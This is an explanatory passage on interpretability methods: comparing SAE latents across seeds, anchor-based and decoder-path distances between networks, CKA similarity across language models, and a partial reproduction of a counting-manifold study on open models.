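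A direct test would be to train several SAEs with different seeds, find each one's latents for the months, and compare the subspaces that these latents span. If the principal angles between the subspaces are small but the individual latents don't match, the proposal is right about the months. Repeating this for many groups of latents would show how much of the overall disagreement between SAEs the proposal explains. If seeds mainly affect which rare features an SAE learns, most unmatched latents should instead point outside the subspaces spanned by related groups of latents in the other SAEs.

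### Matching one network to another

Two networks have no common axes, and their activations may not have the same number of dimensions. One solution is to describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. In the original version, from 2023, Luca Moschella and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the input's activations and each anchor's. Rotating all the activations doesn't change these similarities, but stretching them along one axis does.

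Yu and colleagues replace cosine similarity with a length measured through the network's output. They draw a straight line from an input's activation z to the anchor's activation, divide it into N steps, and add up how much the output changes at each step:

L = Σ ‖D(z_j) − D(z_{j−1})‖

where z_j is the activation after j steps and D is the part of the network that turns activations into outputs. This also handles the ellipse of months. If a second network stretches the activations and its decoder reverses the stretch, both networks produce the same outputs along the line and L is the same.

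This is exact only when a linear map relates the two sets of activations. Under a non-linear map, a straight line in one network becomes a curve in the other, and the two lengths can differ. The shortest path on the manifold would still have the same length in both, but finding it takes a lot of computation. The researchers compared the approximation with true shortest paths on 100 digits and 100 small photographs, and the two methods ranked the distances almost identically, with correlations above 0.99.

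One study trained pairs of autoencoders on the same images from different random starting weights. It described each of 10,000 test images by its distances to a set of anchor images, then used those distances to find the same image in the other network. Matches were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right image comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on. With few anchors, the score was nearly perfect and higher than with cosine similarity. In a separate test, five anchors were enough to connect one autoencoder's encoder to the other's decoder and still produce good images.

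For four kinds of pretrained vision model, the average score was 0.57 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against 0.22 for cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was 0.39 against 0.13. These models don't produce images, so Yu and colleagues trained a small network on top of each one to tell individual images apart, and measured length using that network's output. When they used class scores as the output instead, the result on CIFAR-10 was only 0.05, worse than cosine similarity. Agreement between networks depends heavily on the choice of output. Some of it may also come from the added networks, since they were all trained on the same task.

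### Shared arrangements of words

Hu and colleagues compare networks without anchors. For each language model they compute the similarity between the activations of every pair of words, and then compare the resulting tables. Their score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its basic form, one double-centres the tables as in classical MDS and computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where K and L are the centred tables and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale, however one rotates either network's activations. The researchers use a corrected form because the basic one is too high for small samples.

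At the same relative depth, the score was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, including models from different companies. Scrambling the contexts lowered the score, and language models resembled one another more than they resembled fixed word vectors. The shared arrangement therefore reflects more than which words tend to appear together. The similarity could still come from the training data, because all these models learned from similar text.

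The shifts between contexts also had a common structure. To predict how a new word shifts in model B, Hu and colleagues averaged the shifts of known words in B, weighted by how similar their shifts were to the new word's shift in model A:

φ_B(w) ≈ Σ s_A(w, w_j) φ_B(w_j) / Σ |s_A(w, w_j)|

Here φ_B(w) is the shift of word w in model B, and s_A is the cosine similarity between two words' shifts in model A. The test treated the shifts of 80% of the words as known and predicted the rest. The predicted sizes and directions were consistently more accurate than predictions made with shuffled weights, which were close to useless.

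These results concern the overall arrangement of many words, not curves. The researchers use "manifold" to mean a cloud of activations and fit no coordinates to it. Two models could get a high score and still arrange the months differently, because the twelve months account for only 66 of the 44,850 pairs among 300 words. To check whether the models arrange the months similarly, one would have to compute the score for the months alone and compare it with the scores after shuffling their names.

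### The counting curve in open models

The findings of the line-breaking study would be hard to compare across networks, because they include a curve, the components that build it and the components that use it. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and presents its result as contradicting Anthropic's. A partial reproduction can't confirm or refute the whole account.

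A full replication would have to answer three questions separately: whether the average activations for each character count form a smooth curve in a few dimensions, whether attention heads in the open model rotate that curve to compare the count with the line width, and whether editing the count changes the model's prediction of a newline. The first is the easiest to answer.

Some differences between models would be harmless, such as the same curve having a different orientation, or another model using four heads where Claude 3.5 Haiku uses three. It would matter more if an open model represented the count on a similar curve but compared it with the line width without any rotation. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve would then not apply to the open model, even though both networks share the shape.
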